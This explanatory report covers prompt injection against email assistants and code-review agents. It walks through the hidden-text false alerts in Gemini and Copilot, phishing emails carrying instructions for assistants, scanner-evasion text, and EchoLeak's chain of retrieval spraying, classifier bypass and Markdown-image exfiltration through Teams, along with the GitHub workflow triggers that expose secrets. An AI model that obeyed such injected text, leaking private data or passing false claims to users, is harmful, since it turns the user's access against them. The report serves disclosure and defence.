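# Prompt injection against email assistants and code-review agents: documented attacks and their common structure

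## How outsiders' text reaches email assistants and code-review agents

Email assistants use language models to summarise, search or act on a user's mailbox. Code-review agents use them to read proposed changes to a software project and comment on, approve or act on those changes. Both process text that strangers can write, because anyone can send an email and anyone with an account can propose a change to a public software project. Both also have access that those strangers lack, to private mail, source code or credentials. Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and then attackers used it to make these products use their access for an outsider's purposes.

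### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. The operator (the company or project that runs the product) writes standing instructions, for example to summarise mail briefly and politely. The user adds a request, and the product adds the material the task calls for, such as emails, web pages or source code. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, the prompt. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the operator's part more weight, which can make the model less likely to follow an instruction it finds in an email but can't rule it out.

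Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with attacks that use SQL, the language in which websites query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a query into a form field and the database runs it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can't run that text as a command. Prompt injection works because current language models have no such separation. David C thinks they may never have one, and advises designers to assume that outsiders can confuse the model and to limit what it can do when they succeed.

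Early prompt injection was direct. The attacker was the user, who typed into a chatbot to get past its content rules or extract the operator's hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the chatbot and instead plants instructions, called the payload, in material that the model will read for its task. The user, who has only asked an ordinary question, is now the victim.

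To test the idea, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave it tools to read and send email and look up the user's address book. A model by itself produces only text, so developers describe the available functions in the prompt. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in the agreed format, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. In one demonstration, the assistant read an incoming message containing a payload, consulted the address book and forwarded the message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then have done the same. The mailbox held prepared content and the assistant could not contact any real system, so the demonstration showed that the mechanism worked but did not show whether any email product of the time was vulnerable.

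The same researchers also tested live products. Microsoft's Bing Chat followed instructions they had hidden in a web page open beside it, including kinds of instruction it refused when a user typed them into the chat. They had less success with GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. A payload in a comment inside a software package could steer its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs.

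"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker leaves a payload on a web page and waits for a model to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to a chosen target. The paper's example of active delivery is email. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project, works the same way because the attacker chooses which project receives the text.

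### An email assistant answers a question

Suppose an employee asks an assistant what the company agreed with a supplier about delivery dates. The question is one part of the prompt, and only the employee can write it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack that used a single email, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, accepts questions only from authenticated members of the organisation.

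The model's training did not include the company's mail, so the product first searches for relevant passages and copies them into the prompt. This step is called retrieval, and the whole arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can search the emails and files that the employee has permission to read. An outsider who cannot query the assistant directly can still send the employee a message about suppliers and delivery dates. If the search ranks the message as relevant, the product copies it into the prompt alongside the contract and the internal correspondence. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to stop the message because it contains only text and no malicious attachment.

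The model then writes an answer with all of this in its context. What a payload can achieve depends on the assistant's tools. The mock assistant of 2023 could send mail, so a payload could include an instruction to do so. Copilot, as Reddy and Gujral describe it, could not send an email on its own, which closes the most obvious route for exfiltration (moving data from the victim's system to the attacker).

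Displaying the assistant's answer can still leak data, though less obviously. The answer usually comes as Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, which the employee's browser or mail program renders as a formatted page. If the answer contains an image, the browser requests that image from the web address given in the answer. The address can contain any text, including text copied from the contract, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it in the server's records. A link works the same way but sends nothing until the employee follows it. An attack that needs the victim to follow a link is called one-click, and one that needs no action on the malicious item is called zero-click.

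Operators put checks before and after the model. Copilot had an injection classifier, a separate model that tries to detect planted instructions before the assistant reads them. It also had a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. The same prompt still contains an employee's question, an outsider's email and the files the outsider wants.

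### A code-review agent reads a pull request

Software projects keep their code in repositories on a code host such as GitHub or GitLab. To propose a change on GitHub, an outsider typically copies the repository (the copy is called a fork), edits the copy and opens a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. The contributor writes the pull request's title, description and edits, often called the diff. On a public project, other account holders can usually add comments and open issues, which are bug reports or requests. None of this requires permission to edit the original repository.

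Projects can set up workflows, which are automated jobs that the code host runs when an event happens, such as someone opening a pull request. A file in the repository lists each workflow's steps and its trigger, the kind of event that starts it. GitHub runs the steps on a runner, normally a new virtual machine for each run. For most of their history, workflows did fixed tasks such as compiling the code, running the tests, or attaching a label.

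A runner often needs credentials for such work. GitHub gives each job a temporary access token, the GITHUB_TOKEN, which works only for that repository and expires when the job ends. Administrators can also store secrets for workflows to use, such as the key for a cloud service or the token that publishes a new release. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an automated attack can use the GITHUB_TOKEN within a fraction of a second, so its short life offers limited protection. The same guidance explains that GitHub blanks out secrets in a run's logs, but that this is not a true security boundary because it misses secrets in altered form. A stolen cloud or publishing key can also keep working long after the run ends.

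A code-review agent adds a language model to this machine. Microsoft's June 2026 account of security flaws in such workflows uses Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action as its example. The workflow starts when someone opens a pull request. A wrapper program collects the title, description, comments and diff, builds a prompt from them and passes it to the model. The model may call tools to read other files in the repository, run commands on the runner or query GitHub. The agent then posts its review as a comment. In some configurations it can also edit files, commit the edits or open its own pull request.

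A code-review agent runs with the project's access, but the contributor writes most of the text it reads. The agent may be able to reach the repository's contents, the GITHUB_TOKEN and any keys on the runner. It can also leak data without a browser trick, because anyone, including the contributor, can read a review comment on a public project. Published rules for risky agents include warnings against this combination of untrusted text, sensitive access and a way to act or communicate.

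### Triggers and secrets

GitHub anticipated part of the danger years before workflows used language models. Under its standard trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the version of the project with the proposed change merged in. An outsider could therefore rewrite the file to print every secret on the runner. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that, for this reason, runs from forks get a read-only token and no secrets.

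A read-only token cannot attach a label or post a comment, and GitHub acknowledged that this restriction made common tasks on outsiders' pull requests very difficult. To fix this, GitHub added another trigger, pull_request_target, which responds to the same events but takes the workflow file from the project's own main branch and supplies the secrets and a token that can write. GitHub (2020) also introduced workflow_run, which starts one workflow when another has started or finished, again with secrets and a token that can write. A maintainer can use it to analyse the results of an outsider's pull request and post them as a comment.

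| Trigger | Who can set it off on a public project | What the run holds |
|---|---|---|
| pull_request, from a fork | Anyone with an account | Read-only token, no secrets |
| pull_request, from a branch inside the project | People with write access | The project's token and secrets |
| pull_request_target | Anyone with an account | Token that can write, secrets |
| issues and issue_comment | Usually anyone with an account | The project's token and secrets |
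| workflow_run | Indirectly, anyone whose pull request starts the earlier workflow | Token that can write, secrets |

Maintainers who use code-review agents have a strong reason to abandon the protected setup in the first row. An agent needs an API key to call a commercial model, and the workflow usually holds that key as a secret. When a stranger's pull request starts a run without secrets, the agent cannot call its model. A maintainer who wants automatic review of strangers' changes, which are the changes that most need it, will usually have to loosen a protection.

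GitHub's argument that pull_request_target is safe depends on the difference between running an outsider's code and reading it. The workflow comes from the main branch, so only trusted code runs unless a maintainer adds a step that fetches and executes the contributor's code. Security researchers call that mistake a "pwn request", and GitHub tells maintainers to make sure the workflow only inspects a contributor's code as data. The distinction is clear for a test program but not for a language model, which can follow instructions in the text it inspects. Even labelling pull requests, the task for which GitHub created the trigger, becomes risky if a model reads the title to choose the label and has tools that can reach the token.

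Attackers had exploited these triggers in workflows that used no language model. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) lists several attacks on packages in PyPI, the main public index of Python software. In April 2026, a workflow of the package elementary-data copied the text of comments into a command script. An attacker wrote a comment that the script executed, used the workflow's token to add a malicious file, and started the project's own release process, which published the result. The weakness has the same structure as indirect prompt injection, with a command interpreter in place of the model, and keeping the comment out of the script was already a known fix.

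The number of projects exposed in this way is uncertain. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 7,025 repositories of PyPI packages with triggers that the scanning tool zizmor classes as dangerous. This figure is an upper bound on what an attacker could exploit, because the scan reads workflow files and misses protections set elsewhere, such as a read-only default for tokens. It also does not measure how many of those workflows contain an agent.

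GitHub tightened its defaults during 2026. In June it released a new version of checkout, the standard step that copies a project's code onto the runner (GitHub, 2026). This version refuses the common forms of pwn request unless a maintainer overrides it. GitHub then announced that public repositories would block the pull_request_target trigger from December 2, a month later than first planned, unless a policy allowed it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour. For agents on its own Agentic Workflows framework, GitHub blocks runs from forks even under the ordinary pull_request trigger. GitHub's *Fork Support* describes a setting that lifts this block for named accounts or, with a single wildcard character, for every fork on the site.

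These changes help a code-review agent less than they help a test workflow. The new checkout step controls which code reaches the runner, so it does not stop a payload in a title or description. The default block on pull_request_target does not cover issues or comments. Projects can restrict those triggers too, and in June GitHub (2026) introduced rules that limit which people and events may start a workflow, but someone has to turn such limits on. Without them, a workflow that uses an agent to sort new issues can still process text from anyone with an account while it has access to the project's token and secrets.

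## False warnings in Gmail summaries, and phishing emails written for assistants

An attacker can do harm without taking anything from the mailbox by changing an email assistant's summary, if the reader acts on it. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes such an attack on Gemini, the assistant Google includes in Gmail and its other office software. The attack was a researcher's demonstration and was not carried out on real users. Figueroa wrote about it for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for flaws in AI products.

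### A security alert that Google never sent

Most email is sent as HTML, the markup language of web pages, which can set the size and colour of text. The researcher took an ordinary-looking email and added a passage in white letters of zero size, which Gmail displayed as blank space. When the recipient opened the message and clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini received the invisible passage together with the visible text. The passage contained an instruction to end the answer with a particular warning, and Gemini's summary ended by saying that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a phone number to call and a reference number.

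The alert appeared inside Google's panel, below an accurate summary, so it looked like a notice from Google. Anyone who called the number would reach the attacker, who could pose as support staff and ask for their password.

Phishing emails usually carry a link or an attachment because the attacker needs some way to get the victim to a fake login page or a malicious program. In this attack, the victim calls the attacker and gives away the password over the phone, so the attacker needs no other way to extract it. The assistant only has to write a summary, so removing its tools and its access to other email would not have prevented the attack.

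Figueroa reports that spam filters detected nothing harmful because the email had no link or attachment to check. A filter that examined the styling could have found the hidden passage, and Figueroa advises companies to strip or quarantine text styled to be invisible. This is difficult because legitimate marketing emails also contain invisible text, for example to control the preview line in an inbox.

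The payload addressed Gemini by name and sat inside markup that presented it as an administrator's order. Figueroa thinks Gemini gave it higher priority for that reason. This is an inference from outside the product, and the report includes no comparison with a plainer payload and no success rate. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, since a spammer could send the email in bulk but each recipient still had to ask for a summary. But according to TechSpot, the Gmail mobile app was already producing summaries automatically.

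Google told the news site BleepingComputer in July 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone manipulating Gemini in this way outside the demonstration. This statement deserves some weight because Google can inspect what Gemini processes and outsiders can't, but it covers only attacks that Google could recognise. The demonstration worked despite countermeasures that Google had published after similar reports in 2024.

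Google now describes further protections on a help page for Gemini in its office software. When Gemini detects suspicious content, it may warn the user, omit the malicious part from its answer, or leave the message unsummarised. The page gives no figure for how many payloads these protections catch.

### False summaries in Copilot and in the laboratory

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness. In March 2026, the security company Permiso published *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which describes tests of three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email: a button above the message in Outlook, a chat pane beside it, and the chat in Microsoft Teams. The Outlook button refused to summarise a short email with an obvious payload. When the researchers surrounded the payload with more ordinary business text, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments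 of the payload. The chat pane was usually more resistant, but it followed the hidden instructions in some mail programs. Teams was the most susceptible and added the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary.

Permiso used this to produce a security alert with a link, much like the one in the Gemini case. In some tests Copilot also put recent Teams messages into the link, so the false summary could also be used to steal data. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within a week of Permiso's report in January and finished distributing its fixes on March 11. Underhill (2026) notes in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that the findings do not indicate widespread exploitation.

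Both demonstrations depend on the reader trusting the summary more than the email. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw, told Underhill that people have spent years learning to distrust suspicious emails but don't apply that scepticism to an assistant's output. This is plausible, but neither Permiso nor 0DIN tested it on readers. Testing it would require showing people the same false alert in an email and in a summary, and counting how many acted on each.

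Unlike a false alert, a wrong number in an otherwise normal summary gives a wary reader nothing to question. Ben Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, tested this kind of attack in August 2026 in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. He built a small summariser for Outlook on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it two versions of an invoice email that looked almost identical on screen. One contained 472 invisible characters in addition to the 537 visible ones, so nearly half of the text that reached the model was the attacker's. The hidden text described the visible message as an outdated draft, gave a different amount and date, and told the model not to mention the correction.

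Gibney set the success criteria in advance and ran each version of the email ten times. All ten summaries of the injected email gave the false date and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. All ten left out the real deadline and the name of a person in the visible text. None mentioned a correction or a conflict between two versions. The summaries of the clean email had none of these errors.

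The result shows how complete the substitution can be, but it is weak evidence about commercial products. Gibney deliberately built the summariser without safeguards, joined the headers and body into a single string, and gave the model only a one-line instruction to summarise. The test used one message and one model, run at its least random setting, so the ten runs are closer to one repeated observation than to ten separate ones.

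The August payload combined invisible text with an explicit command, and Gibney could not tell which of the two mattered. A follow-up in September separated them. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Forcepoint forged an earlier exchange inside the email, with false details and no command to the model. The researchers prepared six test emails and varied whether the forged exchange was in plain view, below thirty blank lines or hidden by styling. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the study, counts 60 runs in total and reports that false amounts and dates could reach the summary even when the email had neither hidden text nor instructions.

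A forged thread without instructions can mislead the reader of a summary just as prompt injection does, though strictly speaking it isn't prompt injection. The model repeats a false claim that a person who read the whole email might also believe. Neither removing invisible text nor searching for commands would stop this attack.

### One email with two lures

By the time of these experiments, criminals were already sending emails with text meant for a machine. In July 2025, the email security company Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts in benign-looking emails. On October 7, 2026, it published a fuller analysis of a real campaign, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

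The sample looked like internal correspondence. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, it came from a public-sector domain, and its spam score marked it as trusted. These details helped it past filters that judge an email by the reputation of its source. For the human reader, it included a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body of the message. This old trick stops security software from opening the file but lets the recipient open it. Opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware.

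The same email carried hidden instructions for an assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent and send the recipient back to it. These instructions supplemented the ordinary lure. If the assistant ignored them, the attachment would still be in the inbox for the recipient to open.

Barracuda lists four common ways to hide such instructions, each exploiting a different gap between what a person sees and what a program reads.

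| Method | What the recipient sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments (notes in the source that mail programs don't display) | Nothing | The full text, if the product passes on the source |
| Invisible styling, such as tiny or white letters | Blank space | The full text, often even after the product has removed the styling |
| Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits | A meaningless string, or nothing if the sender also hides it | The string, which the model would have to decode |
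| Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen | Normal text or nothing | Extra characters that can carry or disguise a message |

Whether a payload reaches the model therefore depends on how the product prepares an email before building the prompt. Passing on only the text visible on screen would block most of these methods, but not the forged thread, which is in plain view.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email whose hidden block directed the summarising assistant to add a false priority action, changing the payment details held for a supplier. An employee who follows the summary's task list might make the change and wire money to the attacker. Fraudsters have long asked for such changes in the visible text of emails, where finance staff learn to look for them. Here the request appears as a task that the employee's own assistant has picked out. Mascellino places the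 email among Barracuda's real-world examples but gives no victim, date or loss.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was, and it gave no evidence on whether any assistant followed the emails' instructions. The emails show that someone is attempting these attacks, and 0DIN and Permiso demonstrated that two major products could be made to follow such instructions at the time.

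A second invoice campaign targeted assistants that can take actions. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that Sublime Security, another email security company, observed on October 22, 2026. They went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, forged earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. A hidden instruction directed any assistant reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company.

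The attack could work without any data leaving the company, because an invoice that reaches accounts payable from the financial controller's mailbox looks as if the controller has already accepted it. Sublime tested the email on several models. Some left out the hidden text, some repeated it in the summary, and others detected it and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email or that any company paid.

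### How common injected mail is

Most emails containing prompt injections seem to target the security software that decides whether to deliver them, rather than an assistant. One from September 6, 2025 posed as a Booking.com invoice. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, its hidden text instructed a language model to classify the message as benign. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar wrote in June 2026 that such attempts account for almost all the prompt injection their employer, Sublime, had been seeing in real mail.

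The sender's purpose can be hard to establish even when the text is available. Scholten and Filar's main example is a phishing email with a block of small grey text far below the visible message. The block resembles a browser assistant's data about open tabs, and part of it is written as if the model were describing its own rules. They interpret it as an attempt to confuse a scanner, but it could also be an accident. The block opens with a stray remark about styling for old HTML editors, so the sender may have written the email with a browser assistant and pasted in part of that assistant's prompt by mistake.

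Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* cites Sublime Security as saying that hidden-text attacks on AI filters make up less than 1% of the traffic it sees. This figure is only an upper bound, and Sublime's categories make it hard to interpret. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for emails aimed at an assistant and "indirect" for emails aimed at a scanner, although both are indirect in the sense used by Greshake and colleagues. In one of its "indirect" examples, an attacker tried to make a phishing email look respectable to a filter by copying in text from a harmless newsletter, which contained no instructions.

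In *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, Mimecast, also an email security vendor, objects to this kind of counting. It argues that most of the invisible text security teams find is meant to evade detection, and is prompt injection only when it contains an instruction for a model. Mimecast warns that conflating the two leads to overstated claims about the threat.

A large measurement by Microsoft (2026) supports this. Its researchers looked for hidden prompts in email by searching for a class of invisible characters that security researchers had publicized as a way to smuggle instructions to models. After they excluded some flag emojis that use the same characters, most remaining hits came from mail gateways, mailbox providers and researchers running tests. Then, on February 9, 2026, the daily count rose from roughly 21,000 to more than 1.3 million, and it stayed high on weekdays for about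 three months.

The surge turned out to be conventional phishing. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. The campaign's finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume, and the messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an assistant. Counting the characters alone could have led someone to report millions of injected emails a day. Microsoft searched for only one hiding method and its researchers read only a sample, so the result doesn't rule out real payloads elsewhere in the mail.

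The supply of tools for these attacks appears to be growing. Researchers at Proofpoint, another security company, reported in July 2026 that sellers were advertising tools, from about $150 a month, for making injected emails and PDF files (Underhill, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). Proofpoint described several of the techniques as experimental and had not established that attackers were using them widely. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, which is weaker evidence of attacks than a single delivered email.

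Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks. Barracuda launched an email security product in June 2026, and in Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) its chief executive says that "humans and AI interact" in email, which makes it a bigger target. Sublime Security announced its product for stopping injected email on October 21, observed the invoice campaign the next day and published it on October 26. The timing probably affects which emails are published more than whether they are real, because a vendor benefits from publishing a striking sample and has little reason to say how many ordinary emails it examined to find one.

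Vendors' statements are more credible when they work against the sales pitch, as do Mimecast's warning about overstated claims and Microsoft's report that its hunt for hidden prompts found ordinary phishing. Sublime's statement that attackers mostly target scanners is less clearly against its interest, since it sells an AI scanner. Google and Microsoft are better placed than these security vendors to determine how often assistants follow injected instructions, because they run both the mailboxes and the assistants and could compare injected emails with the resulting summaries.

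## EchoLeak: one email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Unlike a false summary, which does harm only if the reader acts on it, EchoLeak did not need to deceive anyone. An outsider sends one email to an employee whose company uses Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a routine question, private data from the conversation goes to the outsider's server. Researchers demonstrated the attack against the live product, and neither Aim nor Microsoft has reported a real attack that used it.

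*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. It was zero-click, meaning the employee did not have to open the email, but they did have to use Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began only when the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email covered.

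### Getting the email into the prompt

Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. For the attack to work, Copilot has to pick the outsider's email out of all this material as relevant to the employee's question, which the outsider cannot see.

Many retrieval systems rank passages with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector. Passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same with the question and compares it with each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

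sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. If the system retrieves the five best passages, an email enters the prompt only when fewer than five other passages score higher. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot works like this, but Microsoft does not publish the details.

A short email occupies a single point in this space, so only questions close to that point will retrieve it. An attacker could research the target and guess what employees are likely to ask, but Ravia says this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate. The attacker can instead occupy many points, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). This can be done by sending many emails or, as Aim did, by sending one very long email that the system splits into chunks, each with its own vector.

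The researchers first considered filling it with slightly altered copies of the same payload. They expected small random changes to shift a text's vector a long way while leaving the text readable to the language model. They tested this with an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7. In the same model, even the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" had a higher similarity.

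The 0.7 figure does not explain how EchoLeak worked. It is the lowest value Ravia mentions, not an average, and it comes from a different embedding model. Aim did not know which model Copilot used, so it could not choose altered copies that would spread evenly through Copilot's search space.

Aim settled on a simpler approach, an email made up of sections that were each presented as a complete guide to an office topic, such as employee onboarding, common HR questions or leave of absence. The full payload was repeated under every heading, so a question about any of these topics could retrieve a chunk that contained all the instructions. Ravia reports that this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but does not say what the success rate was, how many questions the team tried or how full the test mailbox was.

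Later research suggests that this step is harder than many demonstrations imply. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious text in each of 11 standard search collections and tried 100 ordinary questions on each. A bare payload never reached the top five results. Putting the user's exact question in front of it helped more in some collections than in others, and in one it still surfaced only about 20% of the time. The researchers then queried the embedding model repeatedly to find a short prefix that raised the payload's score. With that prefix, the payload reached the top five almost every time in most collections.

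Such a prefix works best when the attacker knows the embedding model. A prefix that Chang and colleagues built on a small open model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although prefixes built on OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models they tested. EchoLeak's topic headings fall between the bare payload and the optimised prefix, since they make the text relevant without requiring knowledge of the search system.

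Chang and colleagues also found that planted text was less likely to be retrieved when many genuine documents closely matched the question. If Copilot's search behaves similarly, a company with thorough HR guides would have been harder to attack through HR questions than one with few relevant documents.

### An instruction that seemed meant for a person

The email had to pass Copilot's injection classifier before it could reach the model. Accounts of EchoLeak usually call this the "XPIA classifier", after Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection, "cross-prompt injection attack". Microsoft (2025) says it trains its Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The company describes this as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some.

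Aim got past the classifier by writing the payload as if it were advice to the email's human recipient, without mentioning Copilot, an assistant or AI. The payload in the Gemini demonstration instead addressed the assistant by name and was disguised as an administrator's order.

Work email is full of instructions to its readers, such as requests to complete a form or send last month's figures. A classifier that blocked every instruction would make Copilot useless for much of the mail that employees want help with. The language model can follow an instruction that doesn't mention it by name, so Aim could remove the most obvious signs of an attack and the payload would still work.

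Ravia blames the classifier's failure partly on a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help with familiar wording, but the same sentence can be a normal request in one email and part of an attack in another. Ravia considers detection difficult but not impossible, and points to one giveaway in the payload. It included a request for the most sensitive information in the document, the surrounding context or earlier messages, which a colleague would have little reason to write.

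### A link, an image and a trusted relay

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the payload told it to put the stolen information inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft had anticipated this and built a filter that removed links to outside sites before the employee could click them.

The filter checked for links in the usual Markdown form, with the address right beside the link text. Markdown also has a reference form, which puts the address elsewhere in the document under a label, like a footnote. The filter missed links in this form, but Copilot's interface still displayed them as working links. This gave Aim its first complete attack chain, which needed one click from the user.

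The researchers removed the need for a click by using an image, which the browser loads automatically. The filter also missed Markdown images written in the same reference form. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier reported a leak through Markdown images, and Microsoft responded by blocking the exfiltration route, so that its defence would not depend on catching every injection.

The attack also had to get past Copilot's content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser listing where a page may load images, scripts and other content from. Copilot's policy allowed images from more than two dozen sources, most of them Microsoft services, and several entries covered every subdomain of a site. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it.

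A content security policy controls which servers the browser may contact, but it does not inspect the data in an address or control what an approved server does with the request. Aim therefore looked for an approved server that would pass the request on, and found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, which could fetch outside content to embed in a page. This worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.

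The researchers then found a similar function in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy permitted. Teams then contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the stolen data. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would see at most a broken link or image.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described the Teams function in his comments on Aim's report as an open redirect, a page that sends the visitor's browser to another site. Ravia instead describes Microsoft's server fetching the outside content itself. If Ravia is right, the browser contacted only Microsoft, and a company monitoring its employees' web traffic would have seen no unusual destination.

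The payload also helped conceal the attack's source. Copilot normally cites the sources for an answer, but the email contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. This was possible because the citations depended at least partly on what the model wrote. If the retrieval software had added the source list itself, an instruction to the model could not have removed the email from it.

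Microsoft points out that Copilot has only the employee's permissions, so the attacker could not browse the whole company. The demonstrated payload took information already in the model's context, which could include the chat history, files Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee who discussed a planned acquisition with Copilot and then asked about parental leave in the same conversation could have exposed the acquisition.

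### What "LLM scope violation" adds

Aim introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step of EchoLeak. Ravia defines it as a case where instructions from an untrusted source make a language model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Here, the untrusted source was an email from outside the organisation, and the trusted data was the employee's internal material.

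Ravia argues that the term "indirect prompt injection" is too broad to guide the design of defences, and compares it to "buffer overflow", the term for software flaws in which a program writes more data into a part of memory than it can hold. Naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it. Aim hopes that a narrower name for what happened in Copilot will help engineers in the same way.

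Willison calls EchoLeak an extended version of data thefts that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He sees no new pattern in it and no need for a new term. In his view, it exploits the weakness behind all prompt injection, which is that trusted and untrusted text are mixed in one prompt.

Norm Hardy described the underlying idea in 1988 as the "confused deputy", a legitimate program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. In Hardy's example, which SC Media retells, a compiler had permission to write to a directory of billing files. A user told it to save its output there, and it overwrote the bills. Copilot similarly had access that the sender of the email lacked.

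The term distinguishes some injections from others. The false security alert in Gmail was an indirect prompt injection, but its payload contained all the text it needed and used no private data. EchoLeak depended on material outside the email. So did a 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, in which a mock assistant consulted the user's address book on a stranger's instructions, so the category existed two years before Aim named it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak without using the term, as a combination of an attacker's email, access to company content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out.

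Aim's definition also has a weak point in the words "attend to", because Copilot's job is to consider outside emails and internal files together, for example when an employee asks whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract. The harm comes when a stranger's text determines what happens to the internal data, especially where it is sent.

Stated that way, the idea could become a rule that ordinary software enforces: an answer influenced by an outsider's text may not send internal data to an outside address. Microsoft's research system FIDES tracks information flow to enforce restrictions of this general kind. "LLM scope violation" is therefore more useful as a description of what a defence should prevent than as the name of a new attack. Aim also had a commercial interest in the distinction, because it was selling a product to detect such violations.

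### Five months from report to disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April. In May, Microsoft found more security problems around the flaw. It completed the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published its findings on June 11.

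Gruss considered five months very long for a fix of this type. He said it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim withheld its report until the fix was complete. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft has not described the fix in detail. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and options to keep Copilot from using outside communications. Closing these routes did not remove the shared prompt that made the injection possible, and researchers found other attack chains in Copilot in 2026.

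The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to the record published by GCVE (2025), both judged that the attack is simple to carry out over a network, requires no account or user action, and could cause a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also assumed that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. The scores differ because the two assessors classified the consequences differently, not because of new evidence about the attack.

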